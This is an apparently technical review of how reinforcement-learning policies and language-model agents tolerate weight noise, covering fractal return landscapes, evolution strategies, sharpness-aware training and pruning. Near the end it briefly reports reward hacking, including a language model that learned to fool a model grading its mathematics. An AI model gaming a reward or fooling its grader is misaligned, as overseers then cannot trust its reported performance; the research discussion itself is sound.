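They suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. That may be true, but the valleys between runs could also arise because the order of units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, and averaging their weights then combines unrelated units. Two good walkers with a valley between them may therefore walk differently, or their networks may only order their units differently.

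### Finding quieter weights

The paths within a run lead from fragile policies to sturdier ones with similar returns, so Rahn and colleagues looked for such a path deliberately. Their procedure computes an update with TD3, estimates the post-update returns around the new weights, and rejects the update if the average of the worst outcomes has become clearly worse. They didn't minimise the left-tail probability directly, because a policy that always does badly has a low left-tail probability. After 40 gradient steps, this probability had fallen more in policies trained with rejection than in those trained with ordinary TD3.

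The procedure needs many trial runs for every decision. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried an approach with PPO that takes less computation. They replaced the usual critic, which predicts the average return, with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns. They then penalised either lopsided distributions or ones with many extreme outcomes. In Walker2D, the penalty on extreme outcomes cut the standard deviation of post-update returns from 799 to 196 at a comparable return. The standard deviation was 643 with Rahn's rejection method, while the new critic without a penalty raised it to 1,246.

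Hopper improved almost as much, from 234 to 58, and Ant, a four-legged robot, improved from 106 to 77. In HalfCheetah, however, plain PPO was the steadiest, at 265, and the same penalty raised the figure to 413. Jabs and colleagues think the penalties help where the critic's predictions track the actual returns poorly. The correlation between predictions and returns was 0.74 in HalfCheetah and 0.20 in Walker2D, which is consistent with their explanation, but four tasks are too few to confirm it. Still, a policy can evidently become much less fragile without any change to the task.

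### Smooth imitation, jagged reward

Imitation allows a clean comparison between changes in actions and changes in return. In *behaviour cloning*, a network learns from recordings to copy an expert's actions. Its training loss is the average distance between its actions and the expert's in the states the expert visited.

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, made the imitation task as easy as they could. They used a deterministic SAC policy as the expert and a deterministic simulator, and they gave the copying network 1,000 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each. In Walker2D, the imitation loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward swung wildly, even from one update to the next. The researchers then took a checkpoint that walked well, moved its weights in small steps along two training-gradient directions, and ran each altered copy 20 times. Over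 this small range of weights, the imitation loss changed almost linearly, while the reward jumped up and down between neighbouring points.

The swings persisted even when the network received fresh recordings at every training step, so lack of data was not the cause. Bigger networks, other architectures and standard regularisation didn't remove them either. Larger batches and smaller weight updates helped. Keeping a running average of the weights over recent updates greatly reduced the swings across the tasks and never hurt performance.

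Block and colleagues attribute the swings to feedback. A small error in an action moves the body slightly off course, and the next action starts from there. If body and policy together multiply a deviation by 1.01 at every step, it becomes about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps, unless the robot falls first. If they multiply it by 0.99, it shrinks to almost nothing. The researchers prove that in some tasks the loss of reward grows exponentially with episode length while the imitation loss stays small. The proof concerns a constructed worst case. The swings were more benign in Humanoid, despite its more complicated body, and a separate check on a simulated quadcopter also found them benign.

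Rahn and colleagues cloned their TD3 policies and compared the clones with their teachers after an update. The clones' average returns correlated closely with the teachers' in three of four tasks (0.97 or more) and less closely in Hopper (0.75). The left-tail probabilities of clones and teachers correlated strongly in HalfCheetah (0.98) but barely in Walker2D (0.22). A network can thus learn to walk about as well as its teacher without being equally fragile. The comparison is imperfect because the clones received an imitation update and the teachers a TD3 update.

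### When the landscape is fractal

In chaos theory, the *Lyapunov exponent* λ measures this kind of growth. Two trajectories that start a tiny distance δ apart are about δ·e^(λt) apart after t steps. If λ is negative, the trajectories converge. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses 1/λ as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. Growth of 1% per step corresponds to λ ≈ 0.01, so the horizon would be about 100 steps.

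Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, worked out what chaos does to the return landscape. They consider an endless task in which a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as one now. The *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1, commonly 0.99. Everything turns on whether trajectories separate faster than the discount shrinks their differences, that is, on whether

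λ > −log γ.

For γ = 0.99 the threshold is growth of about 1% per step. Below it, halving a small change in the weights halves the limit on how far the return can move. Above it, the theorem gives only

|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ C·‖θ′ − θ‖^α, with α = −log γ / λ < 1.

A rough calculation shows where α comes from. A deviation that starts at size δ takes about log(1/δ)/λ steps to become as large as the motion itself. After that the two trajectories have little in common, but the rewards from then on are discounted by γ^(log(1/δ)/λ), which equals δ^α. With growth of 2% per step and γ = 0.99, α is about one half, so making the weight change 100 times smaller lowers the limit on the change in return only tenfold. A return landscape like this can be *fractal*, with new bumps at every magnification and no slope to follow.

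The main theorem assumes a deterministic policy, an infinite horizon, bounded states, and no sudden jumps in the dynamics, costs or policy. It gives only an upper limit on roughness, and Wang and colleagues note that a chaotic system with a constant reward has a perfectly flat landscape. If the horizon is finite and the dynamics are differentiable, the landscape is provably smooth. In a 1,000-step episode, a smooth slope may therefore exist but be far too steep to be useful. A rule that ends the episode at a fall adds jumps that the theorem doesn't cover.

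Wang and colleagues checked the theory on networks with random weights. A single pendulum gave a smooth curve. The acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, had an estimated α of 0.43 at γ = 0.9. For Hopper, they kept the robot and networks the same and changed only γ, which sets how much later rewards count. The objective along one line through the weights was almost straight at γ = 0.8, uneven at 0.9 and completely jagged at 0.99.

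Trained policies can be chaotic too. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) reports λ for SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment, after small changes to the state of the simulated body rather than the weights. All three produced chaos in the walking and running tasks. In one of these tasks, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after 50 steps. With no policy acting, λ was zero in every task, so the chaos came from the body and policy together. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 were stable and Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic, though all three scored well. Chaotic motion doesn't always reduce the return, since two walkers can be completely out of step and still earn the same return.

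Random actions average the return over many nearby trajectories, which smooths the return landscape. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) uses this smoothing to explain why policy gradients can work on fractal landscapes. In a quadcopter task, however, the averaging removes the narrow peak where the best policy lies. Because of the smoothing, a policy may look more robust to weight changes when an experimenter tests it with its random actions switched on.

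### Many changed actions, little lost return

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often one training update changed a value-based agent's preferred action. They tested two agents related to DQN on 15 Atari games. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

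Late in training, when performance had levelled off, about 5% of the preferred actions still changed with every update. Schaul and colleagues attribute this to the many policies that are equally good. For example, steering has no effect while a character is falling, and going up and then left leads to the same place as going left and then up. In the lemma's terms, such changes have advantages near zero. Most of the changes were not between strictly equivalent actions, but the agents' value estimates for the best and second-best actions were often close. A training method that widened this gap reduced the churn.

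*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how an update also changes the value estimates and the policy in states outside the training batch, and how shifts in one cause further shifts in the other. These changes do little harm to performance over the course of training, but some individual updates may lower it even when the average stays level, since the PPO agents that Rahn and colleagues tested on Atari varied in performance after single updates.

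### Fragile policies and unforgiving tasks

Changing 5% of an Atari agent's preferred actions can leave its score unchanged, while one bad action in 200 can ruin a walking robot's episode. A drop in return after weight damage therefore depends on both how easily the damage causes mistakes and how much mistakes lower the return in that task. These two factors are hard to separate completely, because the effect of a mistake also depends on how well the policy recovers.

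Rahn and colleagues compared policies on the same task, which at least keeps the rules fixed. A larger drop in return in Walker2D than in HalfCheetah is much weaker evidence that the Walker2D policy is more fragile, because only Walker2D ends the episode when the agent falls.

Comparing two layers of one network keeps the task fixed as well, but the size of the gap still depends on the episode's rules. Suppose noise in one layer adds a 0.0001 chance of falling per step and noise in another adds 0.005, which is 50 times as much. Over 1,000 steps, the second layer's loss of return is about 17 times the first's. Over 100 steps it is about 43 times, because the larger loss has leveled off less by then.

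Experimenters can avoid some misreadings of the return by also reporting how long the damaged agent lasts and how much reward it earns per step until it fails. In the Walker2D runs that Rahn and colleagues compared, the return fell by more than half, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent had lost the ability to walk, because its reward per step would have been almost unchanged until the misstep.

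## Why training method affects tolerance of weight noise

Two policies can earn the same return on the same task and still respond very differently to weight noise, partly because of how they were trained. Some training methods optimize only the policy's own return, while others also favour policies that still perform well when their weights change slightly.

### A point or a cloud

A policy-gradient method tries to raise J(θ), the average return at one setting of the weights. Evolution strategies raise the average return of a whole cloud of noisy copies around θ:

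J_σ(θ) = E[J(θ + σε)],

where ε holds an independent random number for each weight. Lehman and colleagues stress this difference because the update rule looks like an ordinary way of estimating the slope of J from small test steps. When σ is tiny, it is one. With larger noise, the rule follows the slope of J_σ instead. For moderate noise and a smooth landscape, the trace formula gives

J_σ(θ) ≈ J(θ) + (σ²/2) · trace(H).

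Near a peak the trace of the Hessian is negative, so evolution strategies in effect maximise return minus a penalty for curvature. The version that Salimans and colleagues made popular also fixes σ, the standard deviation of the weight noise. The algorithm can move the centre of the sampling distribution but cannot narrow it around weights that need precise values, so it avoids solutions that depend on such weights.

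Lehman's group illustrates this with an invented landscape of two weights, in which the return rises along a path that gets steadily narrower. A method that follows the slope at a single point reaches the end of the path. Evolution strategies with σ = 0.12 stop partway, because further along too many of the perturbed weights land outside the path. They get further with a smaller σ.

If the return across the path is a bell curve of height h and width w, averaging over noise of standard deviation σ in that direction multiplies the height by w/√(w² + σ²). At a point with height 5 and width 0.12, noise of σ = 0.12 reduces the average return to 3.5. Further along the path, where the height is 8 and the width is 0.03, the same noise reduces it to 1.9, so the cloud of perturbed policies stays near the first point even though the best policy is further along. With σ = 0.01, the averages are 5.0 and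 7.6, and the cloud moves on.

Evolution strategies can even centre the cloud of perturbed copies on a point with zero return. In another test landscape, the return is high on a ring and zero in the hole in the middle. With σ = 0.16, evolution strategies place the centre in the hole because most of the copies then land on the ring.

### The humanoid comparison

To see whether this matters in a real network, Lehman and colleagues trained ten Humanoid policies with each of three methods: evolution strategies with σ = 0.02, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO and never perturbs the weights at random. All the policies earned about 6,000 points. The researchers then made 1,000 copies of each policy, added noise with σ = 0.02 to the copies' weights, and measured the share of the original return that the median copy kept.

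Policies from evolution strategies ranked highest on this robustness score, followed by those from TRPO and then those from the genetic algorithm. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The test noise, σ = 0.02, was the same as the noise used in training by evolution strategies, so the researchers also tested the genetic algorithm's policies at 0.00224, the size of its own mutations. They still scored below TRPO's policies, which were tested with noise nine times as large.

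The genetic algorithm's policies tolerated weight noise poorly, although every survivor descends from a long line of mutants. The algorithm kept the best 5% of 12,501 policies in each generation, so a policy could pass on its weights even if most of its mutated copies failed, whereas evolution strategies count the failures too. Larger mutations made the genetic algorithm's training unstable, because too few copies kept or improved their parent's performance. Policies that tolerate σ = 0.02 are evidently uncommon in this landscape, and evolution strategies had to search for them specifically.

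The noise had the same absolute scale for all three methods, so some of the evolution strategies' advantage may come from larger weights, which the same noise changes proportionally less. Over 1,000 generations, independent mutations of 0.00224 would move a typical weight by about 0.00224 × √1,000, or 0.07. Noise of 0.02 is more than a quarter of that. The evolution strategies took 100 steps of roughly 0.01 per weight, which could move a weight by up to about 1.

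### A different order in Atari

Such and colleagues expected the evolutionary methods to tolerate weight noise best in Atari games too. They tested 13 games with three training runs per algorithm, and added noise only to the convolutional weights. They found no clear overall trend, but the two policy-gradient methods, A2C and IMPALA (which gathers experience with many parallel copies of the agent), tolerated the noise better than the other algorithms.

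In both experiments, policy-gradient agents tolerated noise better than agents trained with the genetic algorithm. Only the rank of agents trained with evolution strategies changed, which could be due to several differences between the experiments.

The most obvious difference between the Atari and humanoid experiments is the part of the network tested. Evolution strategies maximise the average return under noise in *all* the weights. This favours a small total loss of return but doesn't determine how that loss divides between layers, so a policy could have robust output layers and fragile filters. The Atari agents also differed in skill, whereas the humanoids had matching returns. Measuring each agent against its own score partly corrects for this, but a weak policy may rely on simpler behaviour that is harder to disrupt. Finally, the Atari version of evolution strategies penalised large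 weights. If this left the filters with smaller weights than the other methods did, the same noise would have disturbed them more.

With three runs per algorithm, chance may also have contributed. A fairer test would match the agents' scores, scale the noise to the weights, and perturb the whole network as well as the filters.

Neither experiment explains why policies trained with policy gradients tolerate weight noise so well without any weight noise in training, and Lehman's group leaves the question open. The random actions used in training may help, because they force the policy to cope with slightly wrong actions, and weight noise also harms a policy by making its actions slightly wrong.

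### Sharpness-aware training

A gradient method can also seek flat regions deliberately. *Sharpness-aware minimisation*, or SAM, which Foret and colleagues devised for supervised learning, looks for weights whose worst close neighbour is still good. In reinforcement learning, one update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and use the episodes to estimate the gradient g, the direction in which return rises fastest.
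2. Move the weights a short distance ρ the opposite way, to θ − ρ · g/‖g‖. If the landscape is nearly straight over that distance, this is the worst policy within reach.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point, from the same episodes.
4. Return to θ and update the weights with the second gradient.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) shifts the weights θ a distance ρ in the direction that most reduces the return J. The return at that point is about J(θ) − ρ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of J, so SAM maximises return minus a penalty for steepness. Evolution strategies average over all directions, while SAM uses only the worst one. In a network with many weights, the two objectives can differ greatly, because random noise moves the policy only slightly along any particular steep direction.

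Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, adapted SAM to make agents safer while they are still learning. They measure the distance to the worse point by the change in action probabilities rather than the change in weights. For a simple policy that draws its actions from a bell curve, this makes the agent learn more from rare actions that turn out badly than from ones that turn out well. With ρ = 0.1, their formula makes the gradient for an action 3 standard deviations from the mean 30% larger than usual if the action turns out badly and 24% smaller if it turns out well. For actions 1 standard deviation out, the change is only about 1% either way.

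This method improved safety, return or both for every algorithm the researchers added it to, on two navigation tasks with hazards and two simulated robots. It also made very unsafe episodes less common, and it consistently beat a version that measured the distance in weights. Applying SAM only to the critic raised return but did not make the two navigation tasks safer, which makes sense because the critic doesn't choose the actions. These measurements cover return and accidents, so they don't show how well the final policies tolerate weight noise.

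### From flat weights to disturbed actions

*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) links tolerance of weight changes to tolerance of disturbed actions. Its theorem implies that if the return stays the same for every weight change of length E or less, it also stays the same when something outside the network, such as a faulty motor, shifts the agent's actions slightly.

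The argument requires a *Gaussian policy* with a fixed spread, which computes an average action μ(s) for each state s and adds random noise of constant size. Shifting every action by d then has exactly the same effect as changing the average to μ(s) + d. What remains is to find a weight change δ that produces this shift, which for small changes means solving

M(s)δ = d,

where M(s) is the matrix from earlier that converts weight changes into action changes, also called the Jacobian. A solution exists for every d only if the matrix has *full rank*, meaning that the weights can push the action in every direction. Let m be the smallest of its stretching factors (its smallest singular value). The shortest solution then has a length of at most ‖d‖/m, so the flat region covers every shift up to a size of m·E. With E = 0.5 and m = 0.2, the policy tolerates any shift of up to 0.1.

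Full rank is easy to achieve in one state, since a Humanoid action has 17 components and the network has 167,000 weights. A whole episode is harder because, if a motor misfires differently at each of 1,000 steps, a single weight change has to reproduce 17,000 numbers. Similar states have similar derivatives, so the required change may be far longer than E. A constant push is much easier to reproduce, because changing the output layer's biases is enough.

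The theorem also assumes perfect flatness, which real policies rarely have. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* relaxes this assumption by letting the return fall a little within the region, but it has to assume in exchange that the reward changes smoothly with the action. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, whose actions are strings of text with no obvious distance between them.

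Lee and Yoon argue that a policy that tolerates disturbed actions also tolerates changed physics and changed rewards, and they report that flatter landscapes helped consistently in simulations of all three. The converse of the theorem doesn't hold, because a policy that copes with disturbed actions may still have a large ‖M‖ and so fail under weight noise. Training with random actions can therefore explain only part of TRPO's good result.

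### Training language-model agents with noise

*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* tests how much noise during training protects an agent from later damage. It compares four training methods on a language model with 1.5 billion weights. One adds no noise, one adds equal random noise to all hidden units in the feed-forward layers, and one uses SAM. The fourth is the paper's own method, SPrPO. After every update, it estimates how strongly each unit affects the training objective, and in the next round it adds less noise to the more sensitive units.

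The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs. ALFWorld is a set of household chores that the agent carries out through text commands. The 0.20 noise is multiplicative, and the 6-bit and 4-bit rows give results for weights stored at lower precision.

| Task and damage | No noise | Equal noise | SAM | SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, intact | 57.0 | 50.6 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
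| WebShop, noise of 0.20 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 15.2 | 30.1 |
| WebShop, 6-bit weights | 45.2 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| WebShop, 4-bit weights | 9.6 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| ALFWorld, intact | 87.6 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 91.9 |
| ALFWorld, noise of 0.20 | 65.0 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 75.9 |
| ALFWorld, 6-bit weights | 87.0 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 91.2 |
| ALFWorld, 4-bit weights | 47.8 | 39.2 | 59.6 | 48.1 |

Rounding weights to 4 bits introduces about four times as much error as rounding them to 6 bits. The rounding works on groups of 128 weights and spaces the allowed values evenly up to the largest weight in the group. If the weights follow a bell curve, the typical rounding error is about 2.6% of a typical weight at 6 bits and 11% at 4 bits.

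SPrPO did best in six of the eight rows, but at 4 bits the SPrPO agent completed fewer WebShop tasks than the agent trained without noise, and about the same share of ALFWorld tasks. SAM was the best method for 4-bit ALFWorld and the worst in all three rows for damaged WebShop agents. Tolerance of one kind of damage is therefore a poor predictor of tolerance of another.

Equal noise helped in ALFWorld but not in WebShop, even against the type of noise the agent had trained with. It also lowered the intact WebShop agent's success rate by six points. When the experimenters added noise to the weights themselves, training collapsed. Noise in training evidently has to be mild enough for the agent to keep learning. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, also train language models with noise in their hidden states, mainly to handle small mismatches between the software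 that trains a model and the software that runs it.

### Flatness and varied answers

In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) applied SAM when training language models to solve mathematics problems. The baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. To save computation, they took a SAM step only at every fifth or tenth update.

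The researchers then added noise to the weights, scaled to the size of the weights, and measured how much the training loss rose. It rose by 0.4434 with GRPO alone and by 0.0598 with SAM, about a seventh as much. The two models had nearly equal accuracy on a single attempt, at 15.6% and 15.2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained with SAM solved 67.3% of the problems and the other solved 64.8%. The uncertainty ranges of these two figures overlap, but the gain appeared with all three training algorithms they tested, on two base models.

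Their explanation is that ordinary training concentrates on a few correct solutions and neglects rarer ones, while the SAM step limits this. Averaged over the five test sets, 6.3% of all problems were solvable by the original model but not by the GRPO model, compared with 2.8% with SAM. However, SAM can lower single-attempt accuracy. On a programming test, it raised the success rate over 256 attempts from 85.6% to 89.6% but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 56.7% to 54.5%.

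The noise test is limited because it measured the loss on fixed answers to 32 training problems, rather than how many problems the noisy models could solve.

### Evolution strategies at a billion weights

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that evolution strategies can fine-tune all the weights of a large language model. Many researchers had assumed this would not work, because random noise explores so little of a space with billions of dimensions. The paper reports better results than standard reinforcement learning in several respects, including steadier training and less *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing the task.

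Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that the parent model can keep improving during evolution strategies training even though every noisy copy scores worse than it does. They argue that random exploration in so many dimensions lowers the copies' scores but still reveals good directions, which the algorithm combines into an improvement.

In a hypothetical example, the parent scores 0.50. Noise across its billions of weights lowers each copy's score by about 0.10, and this loss barely varies between copies because so many small effects average out. A copy's position along the uphill direction adds or subtracts about 0.01. The copies therefore score around 0.40, and even the best of 30 reaches only about 0.42. Comparing the copies with each other cancels the shared loss and leaves the differences of about 0.01, which show which direction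 is uphill. Averaging also cancels much of the random movement, so the parent can take a short step uphill without losing the 0.10.

This limits what we can conclude from the humanoid experiment. Evolution strategies raise the average score of the perturbed policies, but the unperturbed policy can score well above that average throughout training. A model can therefore train with weight noise and still not tolerate noise of that size.

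It is also unclear whether less reward hacking is related to flatness. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that hacks often sit on sharp peaks. In one of its training runs, a language model graded another model's mathematics, and the gradient grew steeper as the graded model began to fool the grader. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubts that hacks are more brittle in general, because "reward hacking" is a human category that need not correspond to anything distinctive in the weights. The training run shows that reward hacking and sharpness can occur together, but a wrong solution can also lie in a flat region.

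### Equal competence, unequal sensitivity

The humanoid policies trained with evolution strategies, TRPO and the genetic algorithm walked equally well, as measured by return, but had clearly different robustness scores. Sensitivity to weight noise is therefore not a measure of competence. A fragile policy does not necessarily contain a more elaborate skill than a sturdy one, since the training method alone can cause the difference in sensitivity.

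The same caution applies to comparisons between layers of one network. SPrPO gives more noise to some units than to others, and SAM pushes the policy away from the directions that are steepest at the time. Either could change which layer looks most fragile without changing what the agent can do. If a layer is the most sensitive only under a particular training method, its sensitivity probably reflects that method more than where the skill is stored.

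Damaged agents can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the main skill. In one ALFWorld chore, the agent trained without noise had to put two bars of soap in a bin. Under weight noise of 0.20, it sensibly tried to pick up a bar of soap but left out the tags that the program requires around every command, so nothing happened. Six of its nine outputs had this fault. When the experimenters restored the tags on the first failed command, the program accepted it, though this doesn't prove that the agent would have finished the chore. In WebShop, an agent with 6-bit weights found a suitable blouse and selected the right colour and size, but then kept clicking on the size until it ran out of steps and never bought the blouse.

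## How many weights a policy needs

Removing weights from a policy can test three different things, and the results can differ greatly for the same agent. Running the damaged policy without further training shows what the finished network relies on. Training the remaining weights further shows whether a smaller network can hold the same skill. Training with most weights fixed at zero from the start shows whether a small network can *learn* the skill.

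### Which weights go first

*Magnitude pruning*, the most widely used method, deletes the weights closest to zero. Deleting a weight θ_i moves the policy by −θ_i along one axis of the return landscape. Near a peak, where the slope is almost zero, the earlier approximation gives

change in return ≈ ½ H_ii θ_i²,

where H_ii is the curvature along that axis. If the curvature is similar everywhere, the smallest weights do the least harm when they go. Magnitude pruning ignores the curvature, so it also deletes small weights that the policy depends on. It has the rescaling problem as well, because rescaling a ReLU unit changes no action but can change which weights the method deletes.

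### Fragile, robust and antifragile weights

Ul Abdeen and Jin filtered PPO policies by weight size without retraining them afterward. They call weights *fragile* if deleting them lowers the return, *robust* if deleting them barely changes it, and *antifragile* if deleting them raises it.

These labels partly reflect how many weights each test deleted, because the thresholds are evenly spaced and most of the weights are small. The Hopper network, with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, has about 170,000 weights. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the largest would be about 4.5. Deleting all weights smaller than a tenth of that maximum would then remove about 59,000, while deleting all those larger than eight tenths of it would remove about 54. The small weights would probably be labeled "fragile" and the large ones "robust", even if a weight's size had nothing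 to do with its importance. A fairer test would delete the same number of weights from each size range, and the same number at random for comparison.

The label "antifragile" is also confusing, because it normally describes something that gains from stress, and here the policy gains from losing the weights. It would be plainer to call these weights harmful, or to say that the policy was imperfect and removing them happened to help. The study also defines "robust" weights in two nearly opposite ways, as those that stress doesn't affect and as those critical for maintaining performance.

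Other scores come from policies that also received false sensor readings. Under strong disturbances, the intact Hopper policy already scored close to zero, so a deletion could hardly lower its score. This makes the labels "robust" and "antifragile" more likely.

### Pruning while the agent learns

Deleting weights gradually during training gives the others time to adjust. Most of the studies below use the same schedule. If p is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed and s_F is the final share of deleted weights, the share deleted so far is

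s = s_F · [1 − (1 − p)³].

The schedule removes weights quickly while many are left and slows down as fewer remain. For a target of 95%, it deletes 55% of the weights by a quarter of the way through the pruning period, 83% by halfway and 94% by three quarters. Pruning typically starts a fifth of the way through training and stops at four fifths, and the remaining weights continue to be updated until training ends.

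*In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024) applied this to Atari agents. For DQN with a 15-layer convolutional network three times its usual width, deleting 90% or 95% of the weights raised the score by 33%, and deleting 99% left it about the same. The scores are averages over 15 games with five training runs each. Widening the network made unpruned agents worse but improved pruned ones.

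Tripling a network's width multiplies the number of weights between two widened layers by nine, so even after 95% of its weights were pruned, the wide network still had between 15% and 45% as many as the ordinary one. The benefit of pruning was small for DQN with the older three-layer network and absent when agents had very little experience to learn from. For SAC, pruning helped in two of five simulated-robot tasks and made no real difference in the others.

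Later in 2024, Ivanov, Larionov and colleagues used the same schedule in *Neural Network Compression for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* to find out how small a policy could get without losing return. They pruned SAC's policy network and then stored the remaining weights at eight bits each. They could delete 98% of the weights in five of six simulated-robot tasks, and 80% in the sixth, HalfCheetah. For Humanoid, one of the five, the network has the same two-layer shape as the earlier example and about 170,000 weights, so roughly 3,400 are enough for the robot to walk.

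Guenter and Sideris (2025), in *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, delete whole units rather than individual weights. A random switch turns each unit on or off during training, and the algorithm learns the probability that each switch is on. A penalty for size lowers that probability unless the unit helps enough, and the algorithm permanently removes the unit once the probability is near zero. This cut large SAC networks to 40% of their original size with little loss in performance. The pruned networks also did better than networks of similar size trained without pruning, so a pruned network may work well only because it was larger during training.

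Throughout training, the surviving weights compensated for the deleted ones, so these results don't show that a finished walking policy could still walk if an experimenter deleted 98% of its weights.

### Dormant and redundant units

A network can lose many weights because some of its units are *dormant*, meaning that their output is at or near zero for practically everything the agent observes. Sokar and colleagues found in 2023 that many units in deep reinforcement-learning agents become dormant during training, and proposed resetting them so that the agent can keep learning. The ReDo-PPO variant mentioned earlier does this. Dormant units can have large weights, so magnitude pruning may keep those weights and delete useful ones instead.

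A *redundant* unit is active, but other units can do the same job. Deleting it can still do a lot of damage until the remaining weights are adjusted, while deleting a dormant unit requires no adjustment. Suppose two ReLU units always have the same output, and each passes it on with a weight of 0.5. Deleting one halves their combined signal to the next layer, which may be enough to make a robot fall. Doubling the remaining unit's outgoing weight restores the policy exactly.

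An experimenter can find dormant units without deleting anything by recording each unit's output over many episodes. The episodes have to include unusual situations, because a unit that is inactive during normal walking might become active when the robot trips.

### Recovery with a teacher

After pruning, a policy can recover by learning from reward again or by copying the intact policy. Livne and Cohen (2020), in *PoPS* (policy pruning and shrinking), argued for copying, because a pruned agent that learns from reward has to explore again with a damaged network, which makes training unstable. Their method trains a large teacher network, then prunes a copy step by step, training the copy after each cut to match the teacher's outputs. The method uses the number of connections left in each layer to set the layer sizes of a new, smaller, fully connected network, which it trains from the teacher.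 It repeats this cycle until it can remove nothing more.

In CartPole, Lunar Lander, Pong and Pacman, the final networks were less than 1% of their original size and still performed well. Two other pruning methods could not get below 28%, 68%, 6% and 8%, respectively, without a significant loss of performance. These percentages depend on the size of the teacher, which Livne and Cohen deliberately made larger than necessary. If a task needs 500 weights, that is 1% of a network with 50,000 weights but 10% of one with 5,000.

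Six years later, *TAP* (trajectory-anchored pruning; Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher to prune language-model agents that had learned WebShop or ALFWorld by reinforcement learning. It removed *channels*, the hidden units in the model's feed-forward layers, along with all their weights. Removing 60% of the channels shrinks a model from 7.6 to 4.2 billion weights. The table shows how often the larger agents completed WebShop tasks after pruning. The intact agent succeeded 78.1% of the time.

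| After removing channels | 60% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Refit the remaining weights, no training | 51.6 | 0.0 |
| Copy the teacher's recorded answers | 66.3 | 56.0 |
| TAP | 68.7 | 62.3 |

The same scoring method chose the channels to delete for the agent with no recovery training and for the one trained to copy recorded answers, so the difference between 0.8% and 66.3% comes from the recovery training. That training was short, using about 600,000 tokens of the teacher's output from 500 episodes. Afterward the agent could do most of the job without the deleted channels, so the fall to 0.8% doesn't show that those channels had held the ability to shop.

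The teacher may simply have taught the skill again, but the refitting method (SlimGPT) provides some evidence against this. It adjusts the remaining weights one layer at a time to keep each layer's output close to what it was before pruning, and never trains the model to shop. It restored about two thirds of the intact agent's success on WebShop and 92% on ALFWorld. The comparison isn't perfect, because SlimGPT selected its own channels to prune and used statistics from the intact agent's episodes. It also failed almost completely at 80% removal. A stronger control would be to prune a model that had never learned the task and give it the same recovery training.

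TAP improves on simple copying in two ways. The pruned agent writes its own responses to situations from the teacher's episodes, and the teacher grades every token, so the agent learns to continue from its own words. TAP also prunes in three stages and rescores the channels after each recovery. At 60% removal, the pruned agent kept 99.2% of the intact agent's success on ALFWorld and 88.0% on WebShop.

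Re-scoring also showed that no single set of channels is necessary. For WebShop at 60% removal, TAP replaced about 15% of the channels that a single cut would have kept. With the same kind of recovery training, the two agents performed almost equally well, succeeding 68.7% and 66.9% of the time.

Learning from reward worked much worse here, as Livne and Cohen would have expected. Li and colleagues pruned smaller agents during further reinforcement learning. After losing 40% of their channels, the agents kept only 42% of their ALFWorld success and 5% of their WebShop success. The test was harsh because the agents lost 1% of their channels at every update and so had only about 40 updates to adapt.

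Agents trained to copy a teacher can also fail by writing invalid commands. Two of the smaller WebShop agents had cut their error in matching the teacher's recorded answers by about 84%. But when they had to write their own answers, 87% to 93% of their steps had a missing or broken action command. Their success rates were close to zero, but those rates are a poor measure of how much the agents still knew about shopping.

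### Lottery tickets

A small network may be able to represent a skill but not learn it. Frankle and Carbin proposed the *lottery ticket hypothesis* for image classifiers, which is that large networks contain sparse subnetworks that can learn as well as the whole network when trained alone. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler looked for these subnetworks, or "tickets", in DQN and PPO agents in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

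They trained an agent, deleted the smallest 20% of its weights, reset the others to their values from before training, and trained again. Ten rounds leave about 11% of the weights and twenty leave about 1%. A ticket found this way consists of a *mask*, which specifies the surviving connections, and the starting values of those connections. To see which matters more, the researchers compared the ticket with three altered versions:

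- one with the same mask, but with the surviving starting weights shuffled within each layer;
- one with the mask shuffled too, so that only the number of connections in each layer stayed the same;
- one with a random mask and new random weights.

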